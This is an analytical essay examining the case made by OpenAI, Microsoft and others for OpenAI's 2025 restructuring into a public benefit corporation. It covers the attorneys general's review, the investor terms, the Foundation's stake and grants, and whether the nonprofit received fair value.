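# The case for OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, as made by OpenAI, Microsoft and other supporters

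## What was restructured, and what the attorneys general decided

OpenAI, the Californian artificial intelligence developer that makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. Since 2019, a for-profit business controlled by the nonprofit has done most of its work. On 28 October 2025, OpenAI restructured that business as a public benefit corporation, a kind of for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Investors, employees and the nonprofit received ordinary shares in it. OpenAI calls the restructuring a "recapitalization". The nonprofit is now called the OpenAI Foundation, and the company is called OpenAI Group PBC.

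Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, and Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, could have gone to court to stop the restructuring. Both examined the plan for more than a year, then allowed it in return for a list of commitments. OpenAI, its largest outside investor Microsoft and several politicians defend the result. Some former employees and a number of charities think the nonprofit gave up far too much.

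### A nonprofit with a business underneath it

OpenAI's founders set it up as a tax-exempt charity incorporated in Delaware. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. It relied on donations. OpenAI (2024) reports receiving $137 million in cash, less than a third of it from Elon Musk, plus computing credits from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Musk, a co-founder, left the board in 2018 and later sued OpenAI.

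By 2019 the board had concluded that donations would not be enough to build AGI, which OpenAI then estimated would take on the order of $10 billion. It therefore created a for-profit arm, which OpenAI (2019) called a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn returns only up to a multiple agreed in advance, which was 100 for first-round investors. Someone who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion, and anything beyond that went to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds. When the restructuring closed, it had still not disclosed the caps in force, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), written by a former OpenAI employee and three advocates who had campaigned against the change.

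Control stayed with the nonprofit's board. Investors signed documents that opened with a warning, and accepted that the mission came before their returns. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake in the business, and only directors without one could vote where the mission and the investors' interests might conflict. In November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, but took him back after nearly all the staff sided with him. In OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to Bonta, the company's lawyers maintain that the nonprofit became stronger as a result, with a larger board and a stricter policy on conflicts of interest. That may be true, but the episode also suggests that the legal right to dismiss the chief executive gives a board less power when nearly all the staff object.

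### What a public benefit corporation is

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires a company of this type to name at least one public benefit in its charter. Its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named benefit. The statute does not rank the three. An ordinary Delaware corporation ultimately exists to increase the value of its stock, so the public benefit form widens what directors may do. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation.

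What the form compels directors to do is another matter. A director meets the duty if the decision is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Directors owe no duty to the people whom the public benefit is supposed to serve. Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the stock can sue over the balancing, which for OpenAI, at its valuation in October 2025, meant a holding of about $10 billion. (After a stock market listing, $2 million worth of shares would do.)

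No court had ruled on these duties until 29 July 2026. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026) describes the case. A private company that needed capital issued convertible debt to two existing investors, which would raise their holding from about 25% to nearly 85%, and other stockholders sued the directors who had negotiated the deal. The judge held that directors of a public benefit corporation cannot aim only to maximise value for stockholders, even when they sell control. He then applied the lenient statutory test and dismissed the claims. Directors who put a mission first are thus fairly safe from shareholder lawsuits, as are directors who put it second, provided that they inform themselves and have no conflict of interest.

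Whether OpenAI's mission binds the company therefore depends less on the corporate form than on who picks the directors, and OpenAI changed that part of its plan.

### The first plan and the reversal

OpenAI published its first plan on 27 December 2024. The for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation and "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would exchange its interest for shares, at a value set by independent financial advisers, and hire staff to do charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI said the plan would also improve the position of the nonprofit, which could not easily do more than control the for-profit under the old structure.

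According to Not For Private Gain, the nonprofit would have had only a minority shareholder's power over the business. The attorneys general would also have lost most of their oversight of the business, because they have authority over OpenAI through the charity.

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI dropped that part of the plan, which Fortune (2025) reported as a reversal. The business would still become a public benefit corporation and lose its profit caps, but the nonprofit would now control it as well as own part of it. In the letter to employees that OpenAI (2025) published that day, Altman wrote that the caps had made sense when one AGI effort looked likely to dominate, but no longer did with many strong competitors. Ten days later OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta that the nonprofit alone would appoint the company's directors and could remove them at any time and for any reason, and that the company would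 need its consent to change the mission or sell itself. In the final structure the Foundation holds the right to appoint and remove directors through a special class of stock, the Class N shares, which is separate from its ordinary equity.

OpenAI and the Delaware Department of Justice gave different accounts of why this happened. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, wrote in May that the board had decided after hearing from civic leaders and after "constructive dialogue" with the two attorneys general. The Department credited the attorneys general with the initiative, writing in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) that OpenAI announced the new plan "after engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta.

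The two versions can both be true, but the dates better support Delaware's. Jennings had been reviewing OpenAI's intentions for eleven weeks when the first plan came out, and that plan still took the business away from the nonprofit. OpenAI gave way only after months of talks with officials who could sue. When the restructuring closed, Taylor came close to conceding this in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), writing that OpenAI had made several changes as a result of the discussions and was better for them.

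OpenAI faced other pressures too. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. Not For Private Gain also cites a Financial Times report from February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting powers for the nonprofit, possibly to fend off a takeover bid by Musk. If that report was right, the board had its own reason to want nonprofit control months before it announced the change.

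### The review, and what "no objection" means

Delaware had authority over the restructuring because OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation. A charity has no owners to sue if its directors give up its property for too little, so Delaware law makes the attorney general the representative of its beneficiaries. In OpenAI's case, as Jennings's office observed, the beneficiaries are all of humanity. Bonta also had authority, since California law lets him supervise charities from other states that do business or hold assets there. Private parties are in a much weaker position. The federal court hearing Musk's lawsuit dismissed the claims he brought on the nonprofit's behalf, as OpenAI (2026) noted in an April filing.

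Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024, based on news reports and before OpenAI had published any plan. Axios' *OpenAI's for-profit plan questioned by Delaware Attorney General* (2024) quotes the letter she sent OpenAI's lawyers that month. In it, she asked to see the terms of any deal before it closed and warned against moving charitable assets into private hands "without due consideration". By early January her office had told the court in Musk's case about the investigation, according to Law360's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (2025).

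She hired independent counsel and an investment bank, Moelis & Company, to analyse the transaction. After the May reversal, her office worked on the terms of the new plan. The office wanted the safety mission to come before the company's financial interests, and it wanted the nonprofit to keep control and be treated fairly, both in money and in access to OpenAI's technology.

On 11 September 2025, Taylor announced in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* that the nonprofit's stake would exceed $100 billion and that OpenAI was still working with both attorneys general's offices. The same month, the two attorneys general sent the board a critical letter about reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicide and delusions. They called the deaths "unacceptable" (quoted in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*). OpenAI formally notified California of the transaction on 10 and 13 October.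 On 27 October, OpenAI and Bonta's office signed the California memorandum, which lists OpenAI's commitments. The next day, Jennings issued her Statement of No Objection and the restructuring closed.

A Statement of No Objection is a decision not to oppose a transaction. It does not certify that the transaction is lawful or that it serves the charity's mission better than leaving things alone would have. In the memorandum signed by the California Attorney General (2025), Bonta agreed not to object provided that OpenAI had left out no material facts, that nothing material about its business changed, and that the nonprofit's board approved the deal. He also relied on the premise that the deal was financially fair to the nonprofit, without vouching for that himself. He relied solely on what OpenAI had told him, and he "expressly reserves all rights and waives none". Both his office and Jennings's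 made their non-objection depend on the conditions and kept the option of going to court, as Obsolete reported on the day.

In its April 2026 filing opposing Musk's late request to unwind the restructuring, OpenAI told the court more than once that the attorneys general had approved the transaction, a stronger claim than that they had not objected to it. Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, had rejected that view the day after the closing, saying that the officials "cannot sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct" (Bloomberg Law, *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring*, 2025). Toberoff was right on the narrow legal point that non-objection did not settle a private plaintiff's case.

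To say that the attorneys general "approved" the restructuring overstates what they did. Both had the power to sue, and after reviewing the deal for over a year, one of them with advice from an investment bank, they chose not to. It is hard to infer much about the deal's merits from that choice, because an attorney general may decline to sue for unrelated reasons. Obsolete suggests that politics may have played a part, since both are elected and OpenAI had become very powerful. However, the California memorandum goes further than a bare approval, which would have ended the matter. It stays in force until both sides agree in writing to end it, and a San Francisco court hears any dispute under it.

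### Who owns the company

OpenAI's *Our structure* lists Microsoft's stake at closing as 27% and the Foundation's as 26%. Fortune values Microsoft's stake at around $135 billion, which implies that the whole company is worth about $500 billion. The Foundation's stake would then be worth about $130 billion, the figure OpenAI uses.

| Holder | Share of the company | Value at $500 billion |
|---|---|---|
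| OpenAI Foundation | about 26% | $130 billion |
| Microsoft | about 27% | $135 billion |
| Current and former employees, other investors | about 47% | $235 billion |

The $500 billion valuation is approximate because the percentages are rounded. A Microsoft stake between 26.5% and 27.5% would value the company at roughly $491 billion to $509 billion. The company's shares did not trade on any exchange, and the Foundation's $130 billion stake changes with the company's valuation. The Foundation also received a warrant that will give it more stock if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Its ordinary stake is slightly smaller than Microsoft's, but its power to choose the company's directors comes from the Class N shares and does not depend on the size of that stake.

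Supporters make three arguments for this outcome. OpenAI, with Microsoft's support, argues that the mission needed more capital than the old structure could raise. Taylor and Altman argue that the restructuring made the nonprofit one of the best-funded charities in the world. Jennings and Bonta argue that their conditions strengthened nonprofit control and the oversight of safety. Chris Coons, a Democratic senator from Delaware, drew on the first and third arguments in *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025), praising a deal that kept a nonprofit in charge and left the company flexible enough to compete.

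## The argument that the mission needed more capital, and Microsoft's support

OpenAI made its fullest case for new capital in December 2024, in the post that announced its first plan. Altman repeated the case in his May 2025 letter to employees, by which time the board had decided to keep the nonprofit in control. Written out as premises, it goes like this:

1. The mission requires OpenAI to build the most advanced AI itself and to supply it to as many people as possible.
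2. That costs hundreds of billions of dollars.
3. Investors will put in money on that scale only in return for conventional shares, with no cap on what they can earn.
4. The capped-profit company could not offer such shares, so OpenAI had to replace it.

The October 2025 closing statement adds little to the argument for more capital. Taylor wrote that the restructuring gave OpenAI "the ability to keep pushing the frontier of AI", but most of his statement was about the Foundation and its grants.

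### Does the mission require OpenAI to build AGI?

OpenAI's stated goal in 2015 was to advance digital intelligence for humanity's benefit, without needing to make money. In 2019, as OpenAI recounts, it reworded the mission and set out to achieve it mainly by trying to build safe AGI itself and sharing the benefits widely. Altman emphasized sharing in his letter. He wrote that many people around OpenAI in its early days thought only a trusted few should have powerful AI. OpenAI now wanted everyone to have it, he said, but demand so far exceeded supply that the company had to limit usage and run its systems slowly. He described serving all these users as one of the most direct ways he could imagine to fulfil the mission.

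On this reading, the mission and the growth of the business are nearly the same, so anything that slows the business also slows the mission. That is reason to be a little wary, since a commercial company with no mission would want the same growth. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024), Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, similarly feared that under the first plan, a well-funded nonprofit on the side would leave the company free to become a "normal company". He thought the mission had to govern product decisions too, including pricing and safety measures.

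OpenAI's account of its competitors also weakens the premise. Altman justified dropping the profit caps by citing the many strong companies now working on AGI. If those companies will build it anyway, the mission depends less on OpenAI building it too. OpenAI replies that its leadership influences the others, and it credits its progress with prompting competition and new work on safety. This reply is partly persuasive, because a lab without leading models would probably have less influence on how the industry behaves. It supports staying near the front, but it doesn't establish how much OpenAI should spend to do so.

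### The cost

In 2019 OpenAI estimated that it would need $10 billion, but by May 2025 Altman was writing that making its services broadly available "currently requires hundreds of billions of dollars and may eventually require trillions". The December post based its estimate on the hundreds of billions that other companies were spending on AI, which it said showed "what it will really take". An estimate made this way measures the cost of keeping up with rivals, so it rises whenever they spend more.

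Later reports confirm the scale of OpenAI's capital needs. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, cites a July report by The Information that OpenAI had more than $665 billion of chip and data center commitments, and a Financial Times report that put its net revenue in the third quarter at an annual rate of $50 billion. At that rate, the commitments equal more than thirteen years of revenue, before any other expenses. Revenue is growing quickly and the payments are spread over time, but a company with these plans still needs a lot of outside money. OpenAI chose the plans, so the size of the commitments is better evidence of its ambition than of what the mission requires.

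### What investors wanted, and SoftBank's condition

In December 2024 OpenAI wrote that investors wanted to back it but needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". It also complained that the old structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of those financing the mission. Fortune (2024) reported that under the existing arrangements investors would get none of the financial benefit if OpenAI achieved AGI. It said a more traditional structure was likely to change both that exclusion and the limits on their returns.

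The best evidence for this premise is a contract with SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, signed on 31 March 2025. SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) gives the terms. SoftBank and its co-investors would put in up to $40 billion, with the first $10 billion due in April. The second payment, due in December, would be up to $30 billion if OpenAI had completed "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall" (the order in which a company's investors and owners get paid) by the end of the year, or in some circumstances by early 2026. Otherwise, it would fall to $10 billion.

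In the autumn, SoftBank's board approved the remaining $22.5 billion of its own share on the condition that OpenAI complete the restructuring, Muppidi reported in The Information (*SoftBank Greenlights Remaining $22.5 Billion of OpenAI Investment*). OpenAI completed it in October, and SoftBank paid on 26 December. SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025) puts the final total, including co-investors' money, at $41 billion.

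So a very large investor did insist on a new structure. Three details of the contract limit how far this helps OpenAI, though.

SoftBank's condition was that OpenAI change how it divided its profits. In its announcement, SoftBank did not demand that the nonprofit give up control of the business. OpenAI still publicly planned to end that control when SoftBank signed, but SoftBank paid in full after OpenAI dropped the idea. The capital argument can therefore justify removing the profit caps, but it gives little support for ending nonprofit control, even though OpenAI had used it to defend the whole of its first plan.

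OpenAI would also have survived a failure to restructure. Under the March terms, keeping the old waterfall would have cost it up to $20 billion of the $40 billion in funding, a serious loss for a company planning to spend hundreds of billions. But SoftBank was still prepared to put another $10 billion into a company with capped profits.

Any investor would prefer unlimited returns to limited ones, and will ask for them if it thinks it can get them. SoftBank's terms therefore show only what SoftBank wanted and had the bargaining power to get. To show that the mission needed the change, OpenAI would have to show that it could not have raised enough money on other terms, such as a lower share price or higher caps on returns.

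How much the caps deterred investors depends on how high they were. The first-round cap of 100 times was public, but when the restructuring closed, OpenAI had not disclosed the caps for later rounds. If an investor bought in at SoftBank's valuation of $300 billion with a cap of ten times its money, its stake would reach the cap, ignoring dilution, when the company was worth $3 trillion. With a cap of three times, it would do so at $900 billion, which OpenAI has already passed. A cap of three might therefore have been a serious obstacle to investment, while a cap of ten might have been only a minor irritation. The comparison is rough, because the caps limited payouts and not paper value.

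Critics can point to the record sums OpenAI raised before the restructuring, but SoftBank's first payment is poor evidence that the old structure was good enough, because SoftBank paid in the expectation of a new one. Fortune (2025) reported that the SoftBank round was the largest ever by PitchBook's count, and that it valued OpenAI at almost double the $157 billion of its October 2024 round. SoftBank's April money bought rights that would convert into preferred shares of a new company once OpenAI met the condition, rather than an ordinary capped interest. Those shares would entitle holders to get their money back before common shareholders if someone bought the company or it closed down.

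### Fundraising since the restructuring

On 31 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had closed a funding round of $122 billion "in committed capital", at a valuation of $852 billion including the new money. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). Microsoft also took part, and individual investors contributed over $3 billion through their banks.

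When the round closed, at least $55 billion of the $122 billion had not yet been paid. Amazon owed $35 billion of its share only if OpenAI listed on a stock exchange or reached a technological milestone. SoftBank's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) shows its $30 billion due in three equal parts, in April, July and October. SoftBank borrowed all of its July payment, as it disclosed in *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026).

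Even with that discount, OpenAI has raised far more since the restructuring than before it. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, wrote that investors had put in more than $180 billion in total by September. The March round and SoftBank's December payment make up roughly four-fifths of that, if her total includes money that was only pledged.

The new shares probably helped raise OpenAI's valuation, but revenue growth alone could account for the increase. By OpenAI's figures, revenue grew sixfold, from $1 billion a quarter at the end of 2024 to $2 billion a month in March 2026. Its valuation grew about 5.4-fold between October 2024 and March 2026. This comparison doesn't settle how much the new shares contributed, because no one knows what the valuation would have been in 2026 with the caps in place, and SoftBank had been counting on their removal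 since March 2025.

Amazon and Nvidia provided about two-thirds of the round, and both sell OpenAI computing power or chips. Investors that expect business from the company they fund have a reason to invest beyond the return on their shares, so perhaps they would have accepted capped returns more readily than an ordinary fund would.

Amazon's condition poses another problem for the argument. If SoftBank's insistence on a recapitalization showed that the mission needed one, then Amazon's terms should show that the mission now needs either a stock market listing or the milestone. OpenAI has not said this, though the Associated Press' *'We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it'* (2026) reported that the company took a first step towards a listing in June 2026 by filing confidential paperwork with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Such a filing lets the regulator examine a company's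 draft documents before the public sees them.

OpenAI had not gone public by early December. In September Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, telling Fortune that with "everything happening with safety" it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, reports that he then defended OpenAI's "incredibly complicated structure". Altman said OpenAI had put up with it so that it could make decisions not obviously in its shareholders' interest. This fits poorly with the December 2024 post, in which OpenAI treated an unusual structure as an obstacle to the mission. Safety may also not have been the only reason for the delay. The New York Times had reported in June that OpenAI was leaning towards a delay, and that a top consideration was the listing of Musk's SpaceX, whose shares jumped and then tumbled.

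With the listing postponed, OpenAI went back to private investors, who offered less than it had hoped. In late September it wanted at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value* (2026). By 6 November it had received $11 billion at $1.25 trillion, with up to $9 billion more expected, as Deutscher reported. CNBC put the total at $15 billion on 12 November, and the Financial Times reported in early December that OpenAI had extended the round, according to Pritchard's *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round* (2026). The sums are still huge, but the shortfall suggests that the profit caps were only one limit on what OpenAI could raise, and that with the caps gone the amount depends on how investors rate its business against Anthropic's.

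### What Microsoft supported, and on what terms

OpenAI could not easily have restructured without Microsoft, which had invested since 2019. Excluding the latest funding rounds, Microsoft held 32.5% of the for-profit business. To turn everyone's capped interests into shares, the parties had to agree how many Microsoft would receive. Microsoft also had exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology and a right of first refusal to supply its computing power, and any new investor would want to know what would happen to those rights. When Altman announced the revised plan in May 2025, he said OpenAI still had to work out the details with Microsoft and the two attorneys general.

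The two companies announced an agreement on the day the restructuring closed. In the joint statement, Microsoft (2025) "supports the OpenAI board moving forward" with the public benefit corporation and the recapitalization. Besides its 27% stake, it came out with several other gains:

- It kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, and these now covered models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails".
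- An independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI.
- OpenAI committed to buy a further $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing business.
- Microsoft could pursue AGI alone or with other partners.

OpenAI mostly gained more freedom from Microsoft. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply computing power, so OpenAI could buy it from anyone. OpenAI could also develop some products with other companies and release models with downloadable weights if they met certain capability criteria, and Microsoft had no rights to its consumer hardware. API products, which let other companies' software use a model, stayed exclusive to Azure until AGI, except for US national security customers.

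The expert panel is important, though the statement gives it only one line. Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue both lasted until AGI, so a declaration of AGI could be worth billions of dollars to OpenAI and cost Microsoft as much. With the panel, OpenAI could no longer decide alone whether it had reached AGI. That seems fair between two businesses, but it is more doubtful for the mission. The old exception had kept the most powerful systems out of investors' hands, and Microsoft now had rights to those systems until 2032. OpenAI's argument about capital does not explain why the mission needed this change. More likely, OpenAI accepted it as one of the terms for getting Microsoft's agreement.

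Microsoft's own reasons are commercial. In the statement, it presents the deal as a way to strengthen the partnership and prepare both companies for long-term success. It does not mention nonprofit oversight, names the Foundation only in a list of shareholders, and does not repeat OpenAI's argument that the mission was short of capital. Its support is therefore weak evidence on whether the restructuring served the mission. It does show that OpenAI's largest outside investor would accept a company whose directors the nonprofit appoints, which is further evidence that OpenAI could have kept nonprofit control from the start without driving investors away.

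### The April 2026 amendment

The October terms lasted until 27 April 2026, when OpenAI and Microsoft announced an amendment that loosened the partnership further. Microsoft set out the new terms in a second joint statement.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Until 2032, exclusive until AGI | Until 2032, not exclusive |
| Where OpenAI can sell | API products on Azure only, with an exception for US national security customers; other products on any cloud | All products on any cloud, usually on Azure first |
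| OpenAI's revenue share payments to Microsoft | Until the expert panel verifies AGI | Until 2030, with a cap on the total |
| Microsoft's revenue share payments to OpenAI | Not covered in the statement | Ended |

Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, points out that OpenAI already had deals with the cloud businesses of Amazon and Google, so in part of the amendment Microsoft formally approved what OpenAI had already done. The amendment came four weeks after OpenAI closed the funding round in which Amazon promised $50 billion. Neither company linked the two events, but the right to sell everything through Amazon's cloud must have made OpenAI a more attractive investment for Amazon. If so, the terms of the Microsoft partnership had also been limiting OpenAI's access to capital, and OpenAI could loosen them by negotiation, without changing the nonprofit.

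The amendment also removed most of the financial consequences of verifying AGI. Under the October terms, OpenAI would have stopped sharing revenue with Microsoft once the panel verified AGI, so each company had a financial stake in the panel's decision. Payments now continue to 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and the April statement does not mention the panel.

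## The argument that the nonprofit became one of the best-funded charities

When the restructuring closed, Taylor wrote that the Foundation now held equity worth about $130 billion, making it "one of the best resourced philanthropic organizations ever", and that it would get more shares if the company reached a valuation milestone. If the company succeeded, the Foundation's shares would rise and it would have more to give away. Taylor also wrote that the nonprofit had a direct path to major resources "before AGI arrives".

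Under the capped-profit structure, the nonprofit's main financial right was to the profits left over once investors had reached their caps, and there might have been none for many years. Ordinary shares have value from the start, and a charity that wants to reduce the risks of AI has good reason to prefer money now to the same sum later. But Taylor's case requires more than a large stake. The Foundation also has to turn its shares into grants reasonably soon, and what it gave up must not have been worth more than what it got.

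### How the share rights work

The Foundation's right to further shares is a 15-year warrant, which OpenAI describes as a contractual right to buy stock at a set price. It expires in about October 2040. If the share price has risen more than tenfold by then, the Foundation receives additional shares, and the number increases the further the share price is above the set price.

Suppose a share cost $10 at closing and the warrant's set price is $100. If shares trade at $100 or less in 2040, the warrant is worthless. At $200, each right to buy a share is worth $100, or half a share if the Foundation takes its gain in stock. At $400, it is worth $300, or three-quarters of a share. A tenfold rise over 15 years requires growth of almost 17% a year and would make the company worth about $5 trillion even if it issued no more shares. OpenAI promises "significant additional equity" but did not disclose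 how many shares the warrant covers.

Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant rewards the nonprofit for favoring speed when the public might need caution, which could bias its decisions about releasing models. The concern is slightly weaker under OpenAI's description of the warrant, because the payout depends on the share price at the end of the 15 years, not on how early it gets there. The old structure had a similar and arguably worse problem, since most of the nonprofit's potential gains lay beyond the caps. Still, a charity with nearly all its wealth in one AI company has a financial interest in that company's growth.

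### The 2025 tax filing

On 1 December 2026, The New York Times reported on the Foundation's first tax filing since the restructuring, which the newspaper had obtained. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes the article at length. The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million on hand. By 31 December it held about $140.2 billion of equity in the company and share rights valued at about $26.8 billion.

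These total $167 billion, which is more than the Gates Foundation has and more than the net assets of Harvard University or the hospitals affiliated with Kaiser Permanente. By estimated assets, the OpenAI Foundation is the largest charity in the United States, so Taylor's claim, if anything, understated its size.

About 16% of the total is the estimated value of the warrant, which may never pay anything. The equity alone still exceeds the $130 billion that Taylor announced.

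### What the Foundation has given

The Foundation awarded about $41 million in grants in 2025, nearly all of which seems to have come from a single announcement in December. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) reports that the Foundation chose 208 community organizations for these grants, working on issues such as AI literacy and mental health support for veterans. OpenAI had already promised $50 million for such groups before the restructuring, so the grants are weak evidence that the new structure increased its giving.

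The next plan was much larger, with Taylor (2026) writing in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* on 24 March that the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year. By early December it had approved $1 billion of grant commitments in eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese account of the Times report. The Foundation had therefore approved enough grants to reach its target early, but charities and scientists had still received less than $1 billion.

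| | Amount | Share of $167 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Grants awarded in 2025 | $41 million | 0.02% |
| Minimum planned for the year from March 2026 | $1 billion | 0.6% |
| 5% of assets | $8.4 billion | 5% |
| Health and AI resilience commitment, no end date | $25 billion | 15% |

The 2025 percentage is a little unfair to the Foundation, which held its new shares for only the last nine weeks of the year. The 5% row is a more useful comparison, because US tax law requires private foundations, such as the Gates Foundation, to distribute roughly that share of their investment assets each year. The OpenAI Foundation is not legally a private foundation, so the rule does not apply to it. Giving at that rate would mean spending more than eight times what it planned for its first full year.

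The $25 billion commitment covers health, including cures for diseases, and "AI resilience", meaning technical work to limit the harm AI does. Taylor gave no timetable for it in October 2025, and his March update mentioned only "early investments" towards it. At $1 billion a year, spending the $25 billion would take 25 years, and longer still because part of the first billion is for jobs and community programs outside the two areas. A new foundation can reasonably start slowly, since spending billions well takes staff and good projects. But without a deadline, outsiders cannot tell whether the Foundation is behind.

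The nonprofit's plans have become more specific. The health program starts with Alzheimer's disease, open scientific datasets, and deadly diseases that attract too little funding. Jacob Trefethen runs the program. He oversaw more than $500 million of science and health grants at the funder Coefficient Giving. The nonprofit's work on AI resilience covers AI's effects on children, defenses against biological threats, and the safety of AI models, including independent testing.

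Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs the charity's AI resilience work. He knows the technology well, but it is awkward for a founder of a leading AI developer to direct the charity's money for independent tests of AI models. Two of the other three senior hires that Taylor named in March had also worked at OpenAI. The board was still looking for an executive director.

### Wealth on paper and money to spend

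To make grants, the Foundation needs cash rather than unrealized gains. It can get cash by selling shares, borrowing against them, or receiving dividends or donations. Deutscher reports that the company plans to list in 2027. The Foundation could sell shares privately before then, but a very large sale could lower the price. It had only $14 million at the start of 2025, so it has evidently obtained several hundred million dollars since. Raising $25 billion would be harder, although at the company's March 2026 valuation it would mean selling only about 3% of the company.

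Holding one asset is also risky. A fall of a third in OpenAI's value would have cut the year-end equity by about $47 billion, nearly twice the $25 billion commitment. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*, OpenAI's position is that the Foundation can give more as the company succeeds by keeping its equity and control. That has worked while the valuation has risen, but the money for AI resilience would shrink if something went badly wrong at OpenAI, which might be when the public needed it most.

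New investors reduce the Foundation's percentage as well. As an illustration, take a 26% stake into the March 2026 funding round, which valued the company at $730 billion before the new money:

- Before the round, the stake is worth 26% of $730 billion, or about $190 billion.
- Investors commit $122 billion, which makes the company worth $852 billion.
- The Foundation's $190 billion is now about 22% of the company.

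In this example, the Foundation gets a smaller share of any later growth but does not lose money, because the company has gained the investors' cash or their promise of it. If Amazon's conditional $35 billion never arrived, the Foundation's stake would be about 23%.

The actual percentage may differ, since the last one OpenAI published was the 26% at closing. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), which announced the first $110 billion of the round, put the Foundation's stake at "over $180 billion". That would fit a stake of 26%, or one that had already fallen to about 25%. At the $1.25 trillion valuation reported in November, the stake in the illustration would be worth roughly $270 billion. The Foundation's wealth has probably grown by far more in 2026 than the Foundation has given away.

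### Whether the nonprofit got a fair price

A charity can become very rich from a transaction and still receive less than the value of what it gave up. Before the restructuring, the nonprofit held about 2% of the business as equity, according to 2023 reporting cited in Not For Private Gain. It also had the right to all profits above the caps, which it gave up in exchange for its new shares and the warrant.

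Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks the nonprofit should have received far more. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, he argued that a deal at fair market value would have left the nonprofit with over 50% of the company, because it was selling the gains from AGI going well, which could be worth trillions. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, he wrote that the nonprofit had previously held "the bulk of the profit interests" in a company worth well over $500 billion.

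If the $140.2 billion in the tax filing was 26% of the company, the whole company was worth about $540 billion at the end of 2025. Half of that is $270 billion, around $100 billion more than the Foundation's equity and share rights combined.

Whether 50% is the right benchmark depends on the caps and on how much the company eventually earns. Suppose, for illustration, that the caps let investors and employees take out a combined $400 billion and the nonprofit gets everything above that. The new column below ignores dilution and the warrant.

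| Total eventually paid to all owners | Nonprofit's share, old structure | Nonprofit's share, new structure (26%) |
|---|---|---|
| $400 billion | $0 | $104 billion |
| $1 trillion | $600 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.6 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

With these numbers, the nonprofit does better under the new structure only if owners receive less than about $540 billion in total. If the caps had let investors and employees take $2 trillion, the break-even point would be about $2.7 trillion. In effect, the nonprofit exchanged most of its claim on an enormous success for a more certain share of a moderate one. That trade would be sensible for many charities, but it is harder to defend for one founded on the expectation that AGI might create extraordinary wealth, which the caps were supposed to direct to humanity.

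OpenAI can answer that the outcome in the table's last row was never available under the old structure. If the caps had kept the company from raising enough capital, it would have been less likely to earn trillions, and the nonprofit's right to most of that money would have been worth less. This reply depends on the capital argument being right. The company also points to the warrant, which gives back some of the lost gains. But the warrant would start to pay only at around the level of the last row, and the filing's $26.8 billion estimate is far short of the $100 billion gap.

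The nonprofit got a better deal than people expected early in 2025. Not For Private Gain notes that reports in January put the nonprofit's proposed stake at about $30 billion, or between 9% and 19% of the company, depending on the valuation used. The final stake of 26% was a clear improvement, but being higher than a low initial figure does not make it fair.

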